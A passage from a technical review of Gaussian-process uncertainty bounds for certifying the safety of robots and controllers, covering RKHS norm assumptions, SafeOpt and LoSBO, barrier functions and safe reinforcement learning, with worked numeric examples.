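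If a system has never failed in testing, there are no exceedances. *Goal-Oriented Lower-Tail Calibration of Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (Pion and Vazquez, 2026) describes the same difficulty in searches for a function's minimum. The search depends on the predicted probability of finding a value lower than any observed so far, but there are no observations in that range to check the prediction against. Pion and Vazquez therefore calibrate the Gaussian process below a higher threshold, for example one with 30% of the observations below it, and rely on a fitted error distribution further into the tail. This improved both lower-tail calibration and the search. A tester could do the same with the lowest 30% of safety margins, but the probability of a negative margin would still depend on the assumed shape of the tail.

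### Regions without tests

All these checks compare predictions with results at inputs someone has tested. Suppose two detectors behave identically in every test, but one fails in fog and nobody tested in fog. Every diagnostic has the same value for both. Conformal prediction doesn't help, because fog breaks the assumption that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

The same problem exists on a smaller scale between test points. Ngom notes that widely spaced held-out data can support claims about slow variation but may provide little evidence about fast variation. Tests can also fail to reveal errors in a rare region. If a region contains 1% of the inputs and the band is wrong everywhere in it, overall coverage falls only from 95% to 94%, and 200 random tests have a 13% chance of missing the region.

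A partial remedy is to hold out a whole condition, for example by fitting the model without any tests in rain and then predicting the results in rain. If the predictions fail, the model can't be trusted to extrapolate across weather. If they succeed, that is some evidence that the model can be trusted in conditions that affect the camera in the same way as rain. An engineer who wants to make a claim about snow still has to test in snow, or give a physical reason why the detector should behave there as the kernel assumes.

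## Turning the posterior into a bound that holds everywhere

Suppose a model passes these checks, and its mean minus two posterior standard deviations stays above the safety limit at every input. The bound's confidence level of about 95% applies to one input at a time, so it is not the confidence that the system is safe everywhere. The 95% is also an average over functions drawn from the prior, whereas the system under test is one fixed function.

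### All inputs at once

A pointwise bound holds with the stated probability at each input separately, while a uniform bound holds with that probability at all inputs simultaneously. If the function's values at 50 inputs are nearly independent, a band of two posterior standard deviations on either side of the mean contains all 50 with a probability of only about 10%. If an algorithm uses the band to choose its next test, the bound must also hold after every test, because one failure in 100 rounds can lead the algorithm to choose an unsafe setting.

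Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, study algorithms that search for a function's maximum by testing one input at a time. For a function drawn from the prior and a list of N possible inputs, the half-width of their band in round t is

√(2 ln(N t² π² / 6δ))

posterior standard deviations, where δ is the acceptable probability that the bound ever fails. The formula comes from adding up failure probabilities. A normal variable lies more than c standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−c²/2), which here equals 6δ/(π²Nt²). Summing over N inputs gives 6δ/(π²t²), and summing over all rounds gives δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. With 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.01, the half-width is 4.9 standard deviations in round 1 and 6.5 in round 100. (Srinivas and colleagues write β for the square of this number, which has caused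 some confusion.)

### One fixed function

Widening the band in this way still relies on the prior. Suppose f(x) has prior mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a tester measures it once with a noise standard deviation of 1. The posterior mean is half the result, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.71. Across many systems whose values follow the prior, the two-standard-deviation band contains f(x) 95.4% of the time. But if the tester repeats the measurement on one system and computes a new band from each result, the coverage depends on the true value. It is 99.5% if f(x) is 0, 80% if it is 2, and 43% if it is 3.

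The Bayesian reading of the band therefore describes a population of functions, while the frequentist reading describes repeated noisy tests of one function. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, explain why control engineers usually want the frequentist version. A robust controller works for every system in a given set. If the set contains the real system with probability 99%, whatever that system is, the controller works with probability at least 99%.

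A bound that holds everywhere needs an assumption that excludes the most erratic functions, usually a limit on the RKHS norm. Without one, a function could match every test result and take any value in between, so no band of finite width would be guaranteed to contain it.

### The RKHS norm

Every kernel has its own reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. To build it, start with all finite weighted sums of kernel functions,

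f(x) = a₁k(x, x₁) + … + aₘk(x, xₘ),

and define the norm by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Then add the limits of sequences of such functions that converge in this norm.

The norm limits both the size of a function and how fast it can change. As Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, point out, any two inputs satisfy

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

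Likewise, |f(x)| is at most ‖f‖ times the prior standard deviation at x. So with a signal variance of 1, a function with norm 10 never goes beyond ±10.

Suppose the kernel is squared exponential, with signal variance and length scale both equal to 1. The smallest norm of any function that passes through noiseless results y is √(yᵀK⁻¹y). For results of 1 and 0.5 at x = 0 and x = 1, this is 1.0. For results of 1 and −1 at the same inputs, it is 2.3, and if the inputs are only 0.1 apart, it rises to 20. A limit on the norm therefore rules out large changes over distances that are short relative to the kernel's length scale.

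### The scaling factor β

Let σₙ(x) be the posterior standard deviation after n tests. The bounds in this literature have the form

|f(x) − μₙ(x)| ≤ β σₙ(x) for all inputs x and all n, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The probability now comes from the noise alone. The noise must be R-sub-Gaussian, which roughly means its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Noise that averages zero and never exceeds R in absolute value qualifies. The tester may choose each input after seeing earlier results, which basic conformal prediction doesn't allow.

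Writing B for the assumed limit on the norm and λ for the noise variance used in the posterior formulas, the most useful version is

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The two terms correspond to two sources of error. The posterior mean shrinks the data towards the prior mean, which causes an error of at most Bσₙ(x) even without noise. The rest of β covers the effect of noise. Chowdhury and Gopalan's proof of that part is easiest to follow with R = λ = 1:

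1. The noise shifts the posterior mean at x by at most Sσₙ(x), where S² = εᵀK(K + I)⁻¹ε and ε is the vector of noise values.
2. For any fixed function g, the quantity exp(Σᵢ [εᵢg(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)²/2]) has an expected value of at most 1.
3. Averaging this quantity over functions g drawn from the Gaussian process prior gives exp(S²/2)/√det(I + K), whose expected value is also at most 1.
4. A non-negative quantity with an expected value of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. An extension of this rule covers all n at once. Taking logarithms gives S² ≤ ln det(I + K) + 2 ln(1/δ).

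The log-determinant measures how much the tests could reveal. Each new test adds ln(1 + v/λ), where v is the posterior variance at its input just before the test. If the signal variance and λ are both 1, a hundred tests of one input give a total of 4.6, while a hundred tests of unrelated inputs give 69.

For a norm of 10, a noise ratio R/√λ of 1, a log-determinant of 20 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √(20 + 9.2) = 5.4, so β is 15.4. Reducing δ to one in a million raises β only to 16.9, whereas doubling the norm raises it to 25.4. With β = 15.4 instead of 2, the posterior standard deviation must be 7.7 times smaller to support the same claim. Where noise is the main source of uncertainty, that takes about 60 times as many tests.

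### How the bound got smaller

The earliest bound of this kind, by Srinivas and colleagues, was far too wide to use. It depends on the maximum information gain γ, which is half the largest log-determinant possible for any set of the same number of inputs. The table applies three versions to the example, assuming 100 tests and the smallest possible γ, 10.

| Version | Scaling factor | Value |
|---|---|---|
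| Srinivas and colleagues | √(2B² + 300 γ ln³(t/δ)) | about 1,500 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))) | 15.6 |
| Log-determinant | B + (R/√λ)√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)) | 15.4 |

The last step looks small here only because the example uses the smallest possible γ. In practice, people usually know how fast γ grows with the number of tests but not its value, whereas the log-determinant can be computed directly from the inputs tested. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) say the result follows from Abbasi-Yadkori's 2012 thesis, *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems*, which they say machine learning researchers seldom used. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe derived a nearly identical formula in 2021, and *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) rediscovered the thesis's result.

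The 2024 paper misprints the term under the square root as 2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ), which counts the log-determinant twice. The equation just below it and Chowdhury and Gopalan's inequality, which contains the square root of the determinant, both count it once. The misprint is conservative, giving 17.0 instead of 15.4 in the example.

The other discrepancy can be unsafe. The 2021 formula has R where the later one has R/√λ. They agree when λ is 1, but when λ is small the 2021 formula can make β much too small. Suppose a function with norm 1 and height 1 is tested once, at its peak, with normal noise, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. The 2021 formula gives β = 1.3, and the true value at that input falls outside the band about 19% of the time. The later formula gives β = 4.7.

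When the inputs and the number of tests are fixed in advance and the noise in different tests is independent, the 2021 paper offers a bound without a determinant. The half-width is

Bσₙ(x) + R ‖(K + λI)⁻¹c(x)‖ √(n + 2√(n ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ)),

where c(x) holds the covariances with the tested inputs, as before. It holds for all inputs, but only for that one data set, so it suits a planned test campaign better than a search.

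### An experiment with β = 2

Many implementations skip the calculation and set β to 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with norm 10, defined for inputs from −2 to 2. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements and fitted a Gaussian process with the correct squared exponential kernel. On average, a function left the resulting band somewhere for 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

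That spread of 39 percentage points is very large. A share that averages 27% can have a standard deviation of at most 45 points, and only if every function violates the band either always or never. The band therefore failed in most data sets for some functions and hardly ever for many others, so the 27% average probably doesn't describe a typical function.

The band may have failed because all the measurements were at inputs between 0 and 1, while the check covered −2 to 2. The length scale was 0.14, so over most of the untested range the band was zero plus or minus two prior standard deviations. A function with norm 10 can reach ten prior standard deviations. If it exceeds two anywhere in that range, the band fails in practically every data set, regardless of the noise. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using β = 2 to extrapolate than against using it between measurements.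 It is still relevant to safety, because an algorithm that explores outwards from known safe settings has to extrapolate.

The 2021 study took its measurements and checked its bound over the same range. With 50 measurements per data set and functions of norm 2, its formula gave an average β from 4.2 for δ = 0.1 to 4.9 for δ = 0.0001. The study generated 10,000 data sets for each function, and no function left the band in any of them. Since δ = 0.1 allows the bound to fail 10% of the time, the bound at that setting is wider than it needs to be, at least for these functions.

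### Why the prior can't supply the norm

For most kernels, a tester cannot calculate a plausible norm from the prior they have chosen. If the tester draws a function from the prior and records its values f at n inputs, the smallest norm consistent with those values is √(fᵀK⁻¹f). Since f is normal with covariance K, fᵀK⁻¹f has a chi-squared distribution with mean n. The smallest norm is therefore about 10 on a grid of 100 points and about 100 on a grid of 10,000, and it keeps growing as the grid gets finer.

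*Scale estimation and rate-unbiasedness for Gaussian processes under smoothness misspecification* (2021) connects this growth to a theorem Driscoll proved in 1973. If the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, a function drawn from the prior lies in it with probability zero. Brownian motion, an example in *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (2018), shows why. Its kernel on the interval from 0 to 1 is min(x, x′), and the squared RKHS norm is the integral of the squared slope. A Brownian path is too jagged to have a slope anywhere, so its norm is infinite.

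The kernel 1 + xx′ is an exception, because its RKHS is the two-dimensional space of straight lines. A draw can also belong to the RKHS of a rougher kernel. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) explains that this happens with probability either zero or one. For example, with one input on a bounded interval, draws from a Matérn 5/2 prior lie in the RKHS of the Matérn 3/2 kernel.

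The Bayesian and frequentist bounds use the same mean and standard deviation but apply to almost entirely different sets of functions. Someone who believes the prior should expect the norm to be infinite, so assuming a norm of at most 10 excludes nearly every function that the prior generates.

### The dispute over the norm

In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues suggested that, because the kernel encodes prior knowledge, knowledge of the application might also yield a limit on the norm, but they left the method to future work. By 2024, Fiedler and colleagues had reviewed the mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. For many kernels, the norm is a weighted integral over the function's frequencies that penalises fast variation. This description helps explain the norm, but an engineer would need the unknown function's whole frequency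 spectrum to calculate it. Other descriptions give only lower limits when evaluated at finitely many inputs.

Choosing a very large B doesn't solve the problem, because the band may become so wide that no new setting looks safe. The norm is also so unintuitive that nobody knows what counts as "very large". Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that established engineering knowledge cannot currently provide a reliable bound on the norm. They propose basing safety on a bound on the function's slope instead.

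Recent work has relaxed other assumptions more often than the assumption that B is known. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) allows more kinds of noise but still requires a known B. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) covers kernels approximated by a fixed set of features. Its bound also requires B and adds a term for the part of the function that the features can't represent.

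### Bounds that keep the prior

One reply is to accept the Bayesian reading and make the bound uniform. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (Liu and Kok, 2026) describes a 2019 method by Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche that first bounds the error on a finite grid and then extends the bound to the inputs between grid points. A bound of √(2 ln(M/δ)) posterior standard deviations holds at all M grid points with probability at least 1 − δ. The extension uses Lipschitz constants, L_f and L_μ, which limit how fast the function and the posterior mean can change. If every input is within τ of a grid point, the error can grow by at most (L_f + L_μ)τ from the nearest grid point to any input. A further small term allows for the change in the posterior standard deviation.

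With 10,000 grid points and δ = 0.01, the factor is 5.3, about a third of the 15.4 in the worked example. A finer grid shrinks the added terms and raises the factor only slowly. The prior implies a limit on L_f that probably holds. Alternatively, an engineer can supply a limit from physics, which is much easier than supplying an RKHS norm.

Fiedler and colleagues object that this bound is still about functions drawn from a distribution, so it guarantees nothing about one fixed system. They are right, but the frequentist guarantee is empty if B is a guess. If engineers know a system well enough to defend the prior's length scale and signal variance, using the Bayesian bound seems more honest, as long as they state in the safety claim that it depends on the prior. They can then use the method of Capone and colleagues to allow for uncertain hyperparameters.

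Liu and Kok instead bound the expected maximum of a function drawn from the prior. They use chaining, which approximates each input by a sequence of reference inputs, starting from a single one and moving to finer and finer sets. The difference between f(x) and the value of f at the starting point is then a sum of steps. As the sets get finer, there are more possible steps, but each is smaller because the kernel makes values at nearby inputs similar. This gives a much tighter bound than treating all inputs as unrelated. Textbook versions of the bound have constants of about 90, which Liu and Kok replace with an integral that comes to about 2.1.

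An expected maximum is useful for checking a prior, for instance by comparing it with the worst error an engineer considers possible. But it can't replace a bound on the error of a fitted model, because half of the functions drawn from the prior may well exceed it and the calculation doesn't use the test results.

### Estimating the norm from tests

Another reply is to estimate the norm. A finite data set gives only a lower limit on it, since the real function could have a narrow spike between two tested inputs. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) tries to overcome this by measuring how quickly the approximation error falls as data accumulate, and extrapolating. The method assumes noise-free results and safe access to every input. These assumptions are realistic when the function is a controller that engineers can already compute and only want to approximate,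 but not when they are testing an unfamiliar robot.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm from noisy data as follows:

1. Generate many random functions in the RKHS that agree with the results so far, up to noise. Each is a weighted sum of kernel functions with random centres and weights.
2. Compute their norms and sort them.
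3. Discard a few of the largest and use the largest remaining norm as B. A formula gives the number that the user may discard.
4. If a neural network trained on artificial examples predicts a larger norm, use the larger number. This is an extra precaution, and the guarantee doesn't rely on it.

With about 660 random functions, the method gives 99% confidence that B exceeds the true norm with 99% probability. But the guarantee assumes that the real function's norm and the random functions' norms are independent draws from the same distribution. The user sets that distribution by choosing the range of the random weights. Doubling the range doubles the random part of every function, which roughly doubles B when there are few tests. The method replaces a guess about the norm with a guess about typical weights. The data don't verify the guess about weights, though it may be easier to examine,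 since one can plot the random functions and see whether they look like the real system.

### Bounded noise

If every noise value is certain to stay within ±w, the bound no longer needs a probability. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, find the largest and smallest values that f(x) can have, given the data, the noise limit and the norm limit. In a simplified form with one output and a single λ,

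β = √(B² + nw²/λ − yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y).

The last term reduces β because a function that must bend a lot to fit the results has less of its norm left to vary elsewhere. For B = 10, 100 tests and λ = w², β is at most 14.1, and it is 11.8 if the last term is 60. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so the user can try several at each input and keep the narrowest band. The full method does this with a separate noise parameter for each test, which makes the bound as tight as the assumptions allow.

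Lahr and colleagues' bound also covers biased and correlated noise, such as steady wind on a drone, which the probabilistic bounds exclude. The user still has to supply B, but the formula provides a partial check on it. If the expression under the square root is negative for any λ, the data are inconsistent with the assumed norm, the noise limit or both, though a positive value doesn't confirm either assumption.

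### When the kernel is wrong

All these frequentist bounds also assume that the function lies in the RKHS of the chosen kernel. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe show that for the squared exponential kernel, a length scale that is too short is the safer mistake, because the RKHS for a shorter length scale contains the one for a longer length scale. They state that the bound then holds unchanged, but this is true only if B limits the norm under the model's own kernel. With D inputs, that norm can be up to (ℓ_true/ℓ_model)^(D/2) times the norm under the true kernel. For a model length scale of 0.2 and a true one of 0.5, this factor is 1.6 with one input, but with ten inputs, halving the length scale can multiply the norm by 32.

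A length scale that is too long is worse. The 2021 study generated 50 functions with length scale 0.2 and fitted them with 0.5. For δ = 0.01, six functions left the band in more than the allowed 1% of their data sets. For δ = 0.0001, 13 exceeded the allowed 0.01%. When the team instead generated the functions as random weighted sums of kernel functions, as many studies do, none exceeded the allowed rate, so simulations that use this method can fail to reveal a faulty bound.

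The same paper derives a wider band that allows for the largest difference between the true and assumed kernels. This band contained every function in every data set, but its average width was about 95. A function with norm 2 and signal variance 1 always stays between −2 and 2, so a band of width 4 would contain it even without data.

Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, make a more usable allowance. They assume that some function with norm at most B stays within ε of the real one at every input. After t tests, adding about ε√t/√λ to β and a further ε to the half-width is then enough. With ε = 0.05, λ = 0.01 and 100 tests, β rises by 5. The addition to β grows with t, but at an input tested repeatedly, the posterior standard deviation shrinks as fast as the addition grows, so the total allowance there stays near 2ε. For kernels such as the squared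 exponential, a large enough B makes ε arbitrarily small for any continuous function. Choosing exactly the right kernel therefore matters less, but the user has to justify both B and ε.

### Working backwards from the claim

Since nobody can measure the norm, it may be more useful to ask how large it would have to be for a safety claim to fail. For noiseless tests this has an exact answer. The smallest norm of any function that agrees with the results y and has the value v at input x is

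√(yᵀK⁻¹y + (v − μₙ(x))²/σₙ(x)²).

If two tests find safety margins of 1 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1, and the kernel is squared exponential with length scale and signal variance both equal to 1, then the posterior at x = 0.5 has mean 0.82 and standard deviation 0.17. A function that fits both tests and has zero margin at x = 0.5 must have a norm of at least 4.8, nearly five times the minimum of 1.0 needed to fit the tests. At x = 3, the smallest-norm function that fits both tests is already slightly below zero, so no limit on the norm can support a claim of safety there.

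The function that comes closest to breaking the claim is the posterior mean after adding an imaginary test at x = 0.5 with a result of 0, and it is also easy to plot. An engineer who can't say whether a norm of 4.8 is plausible may well be able to say whether the real system could dip like that between two good results. If it could, the next test should be at x = 0.5.

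## Keeping a system safe while its behaviour is being learned

Testing an input resolves uncertainty about it, but on a real robot the test may also damage the robot. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a method designed to find a system's best setting without trying unsafe ones. SafeOpt is the basis of the conformal method SAFE-BOCP.

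### SafeOpt step by step

The user supplies a list of candidate inputs, a safety threshold h for the unknown function f, and at least one input that is certainly safe. The original version also needs a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how steep f can be. Each round has five steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far and compute the band μ ± βσ. Keep only the part that lies inside the bands from all earlier rounds.
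2. Extend the safe set. An input x′ joins it if some safe input x has a lower bound of at least h + L|x − x′|.
3. List the potential maximisers, which are the safe inputs whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
4. List the potential expanders, which are the safe inputs that would bring in at least one new input if their true value were as high as their upper bound.
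5. Test the input with the widest band on either list.

If f stays inside the band at every input in every round, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe input. Its safety therefore depends on β.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied the method to a drone's controller, using the controller's initial settings as the safe starting point. This version counts an input as safe if the input's own lower bound is above the threshold, so it does not need the Lipschitz constant.

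### How far one test extends the safe set

Without a Lipschitz constant, the length scale decides how quickly the safe set grows. Suppose the threshold is zero, the prior mean is zero, and the kernel is squared exponential with signal variance 1 and length scale ℓ. A noiseless test at x = 0 gives a result of y. The lower bound then stays above zero up to a distance of

ℓ √(ln(1 + y²/β²)).

The table uses y = 1. The last column gives the chance that the farthest input in the safe set for β = 2 is unsafe if f is drawn from a prior with length scale 0.5.

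| Length scale in the model | Safe distance, β = 2 | Safe distance, β = 15.4 | Chance that the farthest input is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 20% |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 43% |

Under the model, this chance is 2% in every row. Doubling the length scale doubles the distance, and one result isn't enough to determine which length scale is right.

With a length scale of 1 and β = 2, the band is widest at the edges of the safe set, so SafeOpt tests there next. If the result at the edge at 0.47 is also 1, that edge moves out to about 1.08. With β = 15.4, the value from the worked example of a guaranteed bound, the first step can be only about 0.06 long, so SafeOpt would be stuck if the candidate inputs were further apart than that.

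### What happens with β = 2

A small β such as 2 keeps SafeOpt from getting stuck, but the confidence band can then fail to contain the true function, as the experiment with 100 random functions showed. Fiedler and colleagues also tested whether such failures lead SafeOpt to unsafe inputs. They generated a function with an RKHS norm of 10 and set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average. They gave SafeOpt the correct kernel and a Lipschitz constant 10% above the function's steepest slope. With β = 2, SafeOpt tested at least one unsafe input in 2,862 of 10,000 runs.

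That function was the worst of 100, and the average was about 4%. But someone tuning a robot has only one function and can't tell beforehand whether it is one of the bad ones.

The team also computed β properly from an assumed limit B on the norm. In the table, performance is how far the setting the algorithm considered best lies above the threshold, as a percentage of the largest possible distance. LoSBO is the team's replacement for SafeOpt.

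| Method | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

With the correct norm, SafeOpt was safe but failed to start in almost a third of the runs. Doubling the norm limit as a precaution raised that share to two thirds.

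### Relying on the slope instead

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, changes only the rule for extending the safe set. After a test at x with result y, an input x′ joins the set if

y − E − L|x − x′| ≥ h,

where E is a limit on the size of the noise. If the threshold is 0, the result is 1, E is 0.1 and L is 2, every input within 0.45 of the test is safe. The Gaussian process has no part in this calculation. It only decides which safe input to test next, so a bad kernel or a small β can waste tests but can't cause an unsafe one. If L and E are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty. SAFE-BOCP, by contrast, accepts a chosen share of unsafe tries.

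LoSBO's advantage is clearest when the kernel is wrong. Fiedler and colleagues gave both methods a Matérn kernel with a length scale four times too long. SafeOpt then broke the safety limit in many runs, even with the correct norm. (The paper reports 12.57% of all runs but only 943 of 10,000 for the worst function. An average can't be higher than the worst case, so at least one of these figures is wrong.)

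The user still has to know the slope limit L and the noise limit E. A slope limit is easier to supply than an RKHS norm, but the experiments used values of L taken from the test functions. If L were set three times too high, which seems realistic for an unfamiliar machine, each test would extend the safe set only a third as far. Estimating L from trial runs doesn't help, because those runs would already have to be safe. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so the user has to set E from knowledge of the sensor.

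The team also did not prove that LoSBO always explores enough to find the best reachable setting, though it explored well in the experiments. Both algorithms need a grid of candidate inputs, which becomes impractical in more than about three dimensions. For such cases the team proposes a variant that directly searches the safe region, which is a union of balls, one around each tested input.

### Predicting how a system moves

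SafeOpt reduces each trial to one number. To keep a moving robot safe during a trial, a controller has to predict where the robot will go. Engineers usually put the prior on the error g of a physical model a, as Kennedy and O'Hagan did:

xₜ₊₁ = a(xₜ, uₜ) + g(xₜ, uₜ) + noise.

Here xₜ is the state at step t (for a pendulum, its angle and angular velocity) and uₜ is the control input. Subtracting the physical model's prediction from the measured next state gives one observation of g for each recorded step. The usual approach is to fit a separate Gaussian process to each coordinate of g. If the bound for each of the n coordinates fails with probability at most δ, all n bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − nδ.

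Predicting several steps ahead is harder because, as Scampicchio and colleagues explain, the uncertain output of one step becomes an uncertain input for the next. Many methods also treat the model's errors at different steps as independent, which can be badly wrong.

Suppose the physical model omits a steady force that pushes a drone sideways. The Gaussian process gives the resulting error a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per step. Its length scale is much longer than the flight, so the error is practically the same at every step. After ten steps, the standard deviation of the drone's position is 10 × 0.1 = 1 metre, and the chance of ending up more than a metre to the right is 16%. Treating the errors as independent would reduce the calculated standard deviation to √10 × 0.1 = 0.32 metres and the calculated chance to 0.08%.

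Errors can be treated as independent between steps when they come from noise that is new at each step, but not when they come from uncertainty about g, because g is one fixed function and the drone meets nearly the same error repeatedly. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, warn that wrongly assuming independence could cause failures in safety-critical applications. Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, show that earlier work on uncertainty propagation had made this mistake, and extend the analysis to continuous-time models.

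A correct simulation keeps each imagined trajectory consistent with a single function:

1. Draw a value of g at the current state from the posterior.
2. Add this value to the data as if it were a noiseless measurement.
3. Compute the next state and repeat.

Many such runs show the true spread of trajectories, but each step adds a row to the covariance matrix. Hewing and colleagues also describe two approximations. One draws whole functions from a model with a fixed set of features, and the other linearises the dynamics while tracking the correlations.

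A controller can also compute sets instead of probabilities. Given a bound on g that holds at all inputs at once, it can find a region that contains every possible next state, then a region for the step after that, and so on. This needs no independence assumption, but the regions can grow quickly because the calculation allows for the worst error at every step.

### Predictive control and barrier functions

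In model predictive control, the controller uses a model to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, measures the new state and plans again. A safe version with a Gaussian process requires every predicted region of states to stay within the safety limits, and the last region to lie inside a zone where a backup controller is known to keep the system safe. If the controller later fails to find a new plan, it can finish the old one and hand over to the backup.

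A control barrier function needs no long plan. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and for every state some control must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The system may approach the boundary, but only at a speed that falls to zero as it gets there. A safety filter takes the control that an ordinary controller proposes and replaces it with the nearest one that meets this condition.

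Suppose a wheeled robot is h metres from a wall and may approach it at up to α(h) = 0.5h metres per second. At 2 metres, the limit is 1 metre per second. If wheel slip makes the robot's actual speed uncertain by 0.3 metres per second, a filter based on the Gaussian process's lower bound for dh/dt allows a commanded speed of only 0.7. At 0.4 metres, the limit is 0.2, which is less than the uncertainty, so the robot would have to reverse. If it can't reverse, no command passes the filter.

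Most methods switch to a backup controller at that point. The algorithm in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) instead collects more data. It applies the control with the highest upper bound on dh/dt, measures the result and updates the model. With high probability, it provably learns enough to find a certified control before the system reaches the boundary. The proof requires sufficiently frequent measurements, a limit on the RKHS norm, and a control that meets the barrier condition with some margin in every state. In simulation, the algorithm kept a car and a quadcopter safe without any initial data.

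Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap (2026) keep a partly unknown system inside a safe set without the filter. They change coordinates so that the boundary of the safe set lies infinitely far away, and the system then stays safe as long as the new coordinates stay finite. The method works only if the system has at least as many independent controls as state coordinates, so it can't be used on a quadrotor, which has four controls and twelve state coordinates.

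### Predictive control with many data

Predictive controllers evaluate the model repeatedly while planning, which is slow if the Gaussian process has thousands of data points. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* replaces the squared exponential kernel with a fixed set of sines and cosines whose frequencies lie on a regular grid. With M of these features and N data points, adding a data point takes on the order of M² operations instead of N². The error bound includes an extra term for what the features can't represent, so it stays valid even where having too few features makes the posterior variance too small.

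The study tested this on a simulated half-metre pendulum that a motor had to balance upright. The physical model was linear and had a slightly wrong mass. The full kernel was the sum of a linear and a squared exponential kernel, because linear functions don't belong to the RKHS of the squared exponential. The controller planned 0.2 seconds ahead and steered towards uncertain states within the safety limits.

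By the theorem, all states and controls stay within their limits at all times with probability at least 1 − nδ, which is 90% here because n is 2 and δ is 0.05. The approximate model explored about as well as the exact one and stayed within the same limits. Its computing time hardly grew with the amount of initial data.

The team estimated the norm limit of 20 from noise-free samples of the model error, which a simulator can provide but a real machine can't. They also fitted the hyperparameters to the initial data and then kept them fixed, whereas the theorem assumes the kernel is correct.

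### Reinforcement learning with sampled dynamics

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that picks a control for each state, over repeated attempts called episodes. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, keep the policy safe during training as follows:

1. Draw M functions from the Gaussian process prior. Each is a complete guess at how the system moves.
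2. Before each episode, clip every function so that it lies inside the current uncertainty band.
3. Choose the policy with the highest predicted reward, subject to two conditions. Its expected cost must stay below a slightly tightened limit under all M functions, and its predicted path must pass through enough uncertainty to be informative.
4. Run the policy, add the data and repeat. Stop when no policy meets both conditions.

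With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected total cost stays within the limit in every episode. This expected cost is an average over random noise, so the actual cost of a single episode can still exceed the limit. The theory covers linear, squared exponential and sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels.

The proof also needs at least one of the M functions to be close to the real one everywhere. With n state coordinates, this requires

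M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ))),

where φ is positive and grows as the required closeness gets stricter. For two coordinates, B = 10 and δ = 0.01, M is more than 10⁴⁴ even if φ is zero. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and say that far fewer samples work in practice. With so few samples, though, the evidence for safety comes from the experiments and not from the theorem.

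In simulation, a Gaussian process version learned to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, and it stayed within the cost limit in every episode over five random seeds. A version that applied the limit only to the posterior mean exceeded it on both tasks.

The team also trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive around a pile of tyres, making 60 decisions a second. The car improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit in three runs. But this version used a group of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

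### Cancelling the forces on a quadrotor

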